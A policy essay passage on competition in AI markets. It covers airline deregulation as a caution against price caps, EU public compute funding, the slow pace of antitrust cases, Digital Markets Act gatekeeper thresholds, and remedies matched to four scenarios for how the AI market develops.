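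US airline regulation shows the risk of regulating prices. For four decades, the Civil Aeronautics Board set fares on flights between states and admitted no new major national carrier. Fares on comparable routes within California, which the board did not control, were often about half as high. In 1978 Congress passed a deregulation law that later ended the board's control of fares. AI prices would be even harder to set. At the rate the OECD measured, the price of a given quality of model halves each year, so a cap set at today's price would be four times the market price after two years. Price regulation is worth considering for AI only if that decline stops and followers disappear.

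### Public compute

Governments can pay for computing capacity and rent it cheaply to universities, startups and safety testers. In 2025 the EU announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. According to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?*, a business initiative pledged €150 billion of this, and the other €50 billion comes from a Commission program, including €20 billion for the first four or five "AI Gigafactories" (large public-private data centers).

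The €20 billion is roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in two quarters at its recent rate. Spread over several sites and years, it will not support many frontier developers. It could do more for smaller specialist models or for outside researchers who test the leaders' claims, because neither needs a million chips.

Much of the money could also go to Nvidia. A government can reduce that risk by requiring publicly funded software to run on at least two companies' chips. The government's ordinary purchases matter too. The Commission has proposed four levels of "sovereignty" for cloud and AI services, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The proposal would still let American cloud companies expand in Europe, although the Commission doubts that their "sovereign" products solve the problem of foreign control.

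### Can enforcement keep pace?

The OECD warns that early action may hamper innovation, while late action may come after a few companies have become entrenched. So far, competition cases have usually been late. The Commission ruled against Google's Android contracts in 2018, but the EU's top court rejected Google's final appeal only in July 2026 (Law360, *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*). That same month, France's investigation of Nvidia was close to finishing after several years (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

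If a generation of AI models lasts six months, the eight years of Android appeals would cover 16 generations. Over that time, a lead with a loop gain of 1.1 per generation would grow 4.6-fold, while one with a gain of 0.9 would shrink by more than four-fifths without court action. Delay therefore does the most damage in markets where leads grow, which are the ones that need a remedy.

The EU wrote the Digital Markets Act to avoid such delays. It gives large platforms, called gatekeepers, a list of duties that apply before anyone proves harm. A company normally qualifies if it has annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The Act presumes that the company's position is entrenched if the service meets both user thresholds for three financial years in a row.

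A three-year requirement is a sensible way to exclude companies that lead only briefly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but it is too long if AI-assisted research makes a lead grow within months. The Commission can designate a company earlier if it expects it to become entrenched. In November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, neither of which had met the usual thresholds.

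Companies can challenge these decisions. Apple did so over its iPhone operating system and app store and lost in July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). The duties applied while the court considered the case, which is a large advantage over a fine that arrives years later. Temporary orders, such as the one that opened WhatsApp to rival assistants, have the same advantage.

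### Remedies for four different futures

Governments have to choose remedies before they know what kind of market AI will become. The last column of this table matches each of Gahntz's four scenarios with one of the remedies discussed above.

| Future | Models | Where power collects | Most useful specific remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable and cheap to build | Chips, cloud, distribution | Limits on defaults and bundling |
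| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable but expensive to build | Computing infrastructure | Resale of reserved capacity |
| Specialized Frontiers | Distinct and cheap to build | Companies with data from one industry | Data sharing within that industry |
| Big AI | Distinct and expensive to build | Frontier developers and their suppliers | Equal access to the best models |

Chip and computing companies do well in all four futures, so reviewing deals like Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is valuable whichever way the market goes. Gahntz also recommends four measures that help in all or most cases: requiring products to work together, making it easier to leave a cloud provider, using public purchasing to support alternatives, and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, takes a similar approach with five possible paths for AI and twenty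 policies.

Rules on portability and cloud switching, and closer review of deals, are also easy to correct if they prove unnecessary. If models become interchangeable without government help, companies subject to a portability rule will have done some unneeded engineering work. A forced breakup or a price cap would be much harder to undo. Governments therefore have good reason to begin with the milder measures and to prepare the legal powers for separation or equal access before they need them. They could tie those powers to warning signs such as a widening gap between leaders and followers, or a cloud company that stops renting chips to its competitors.
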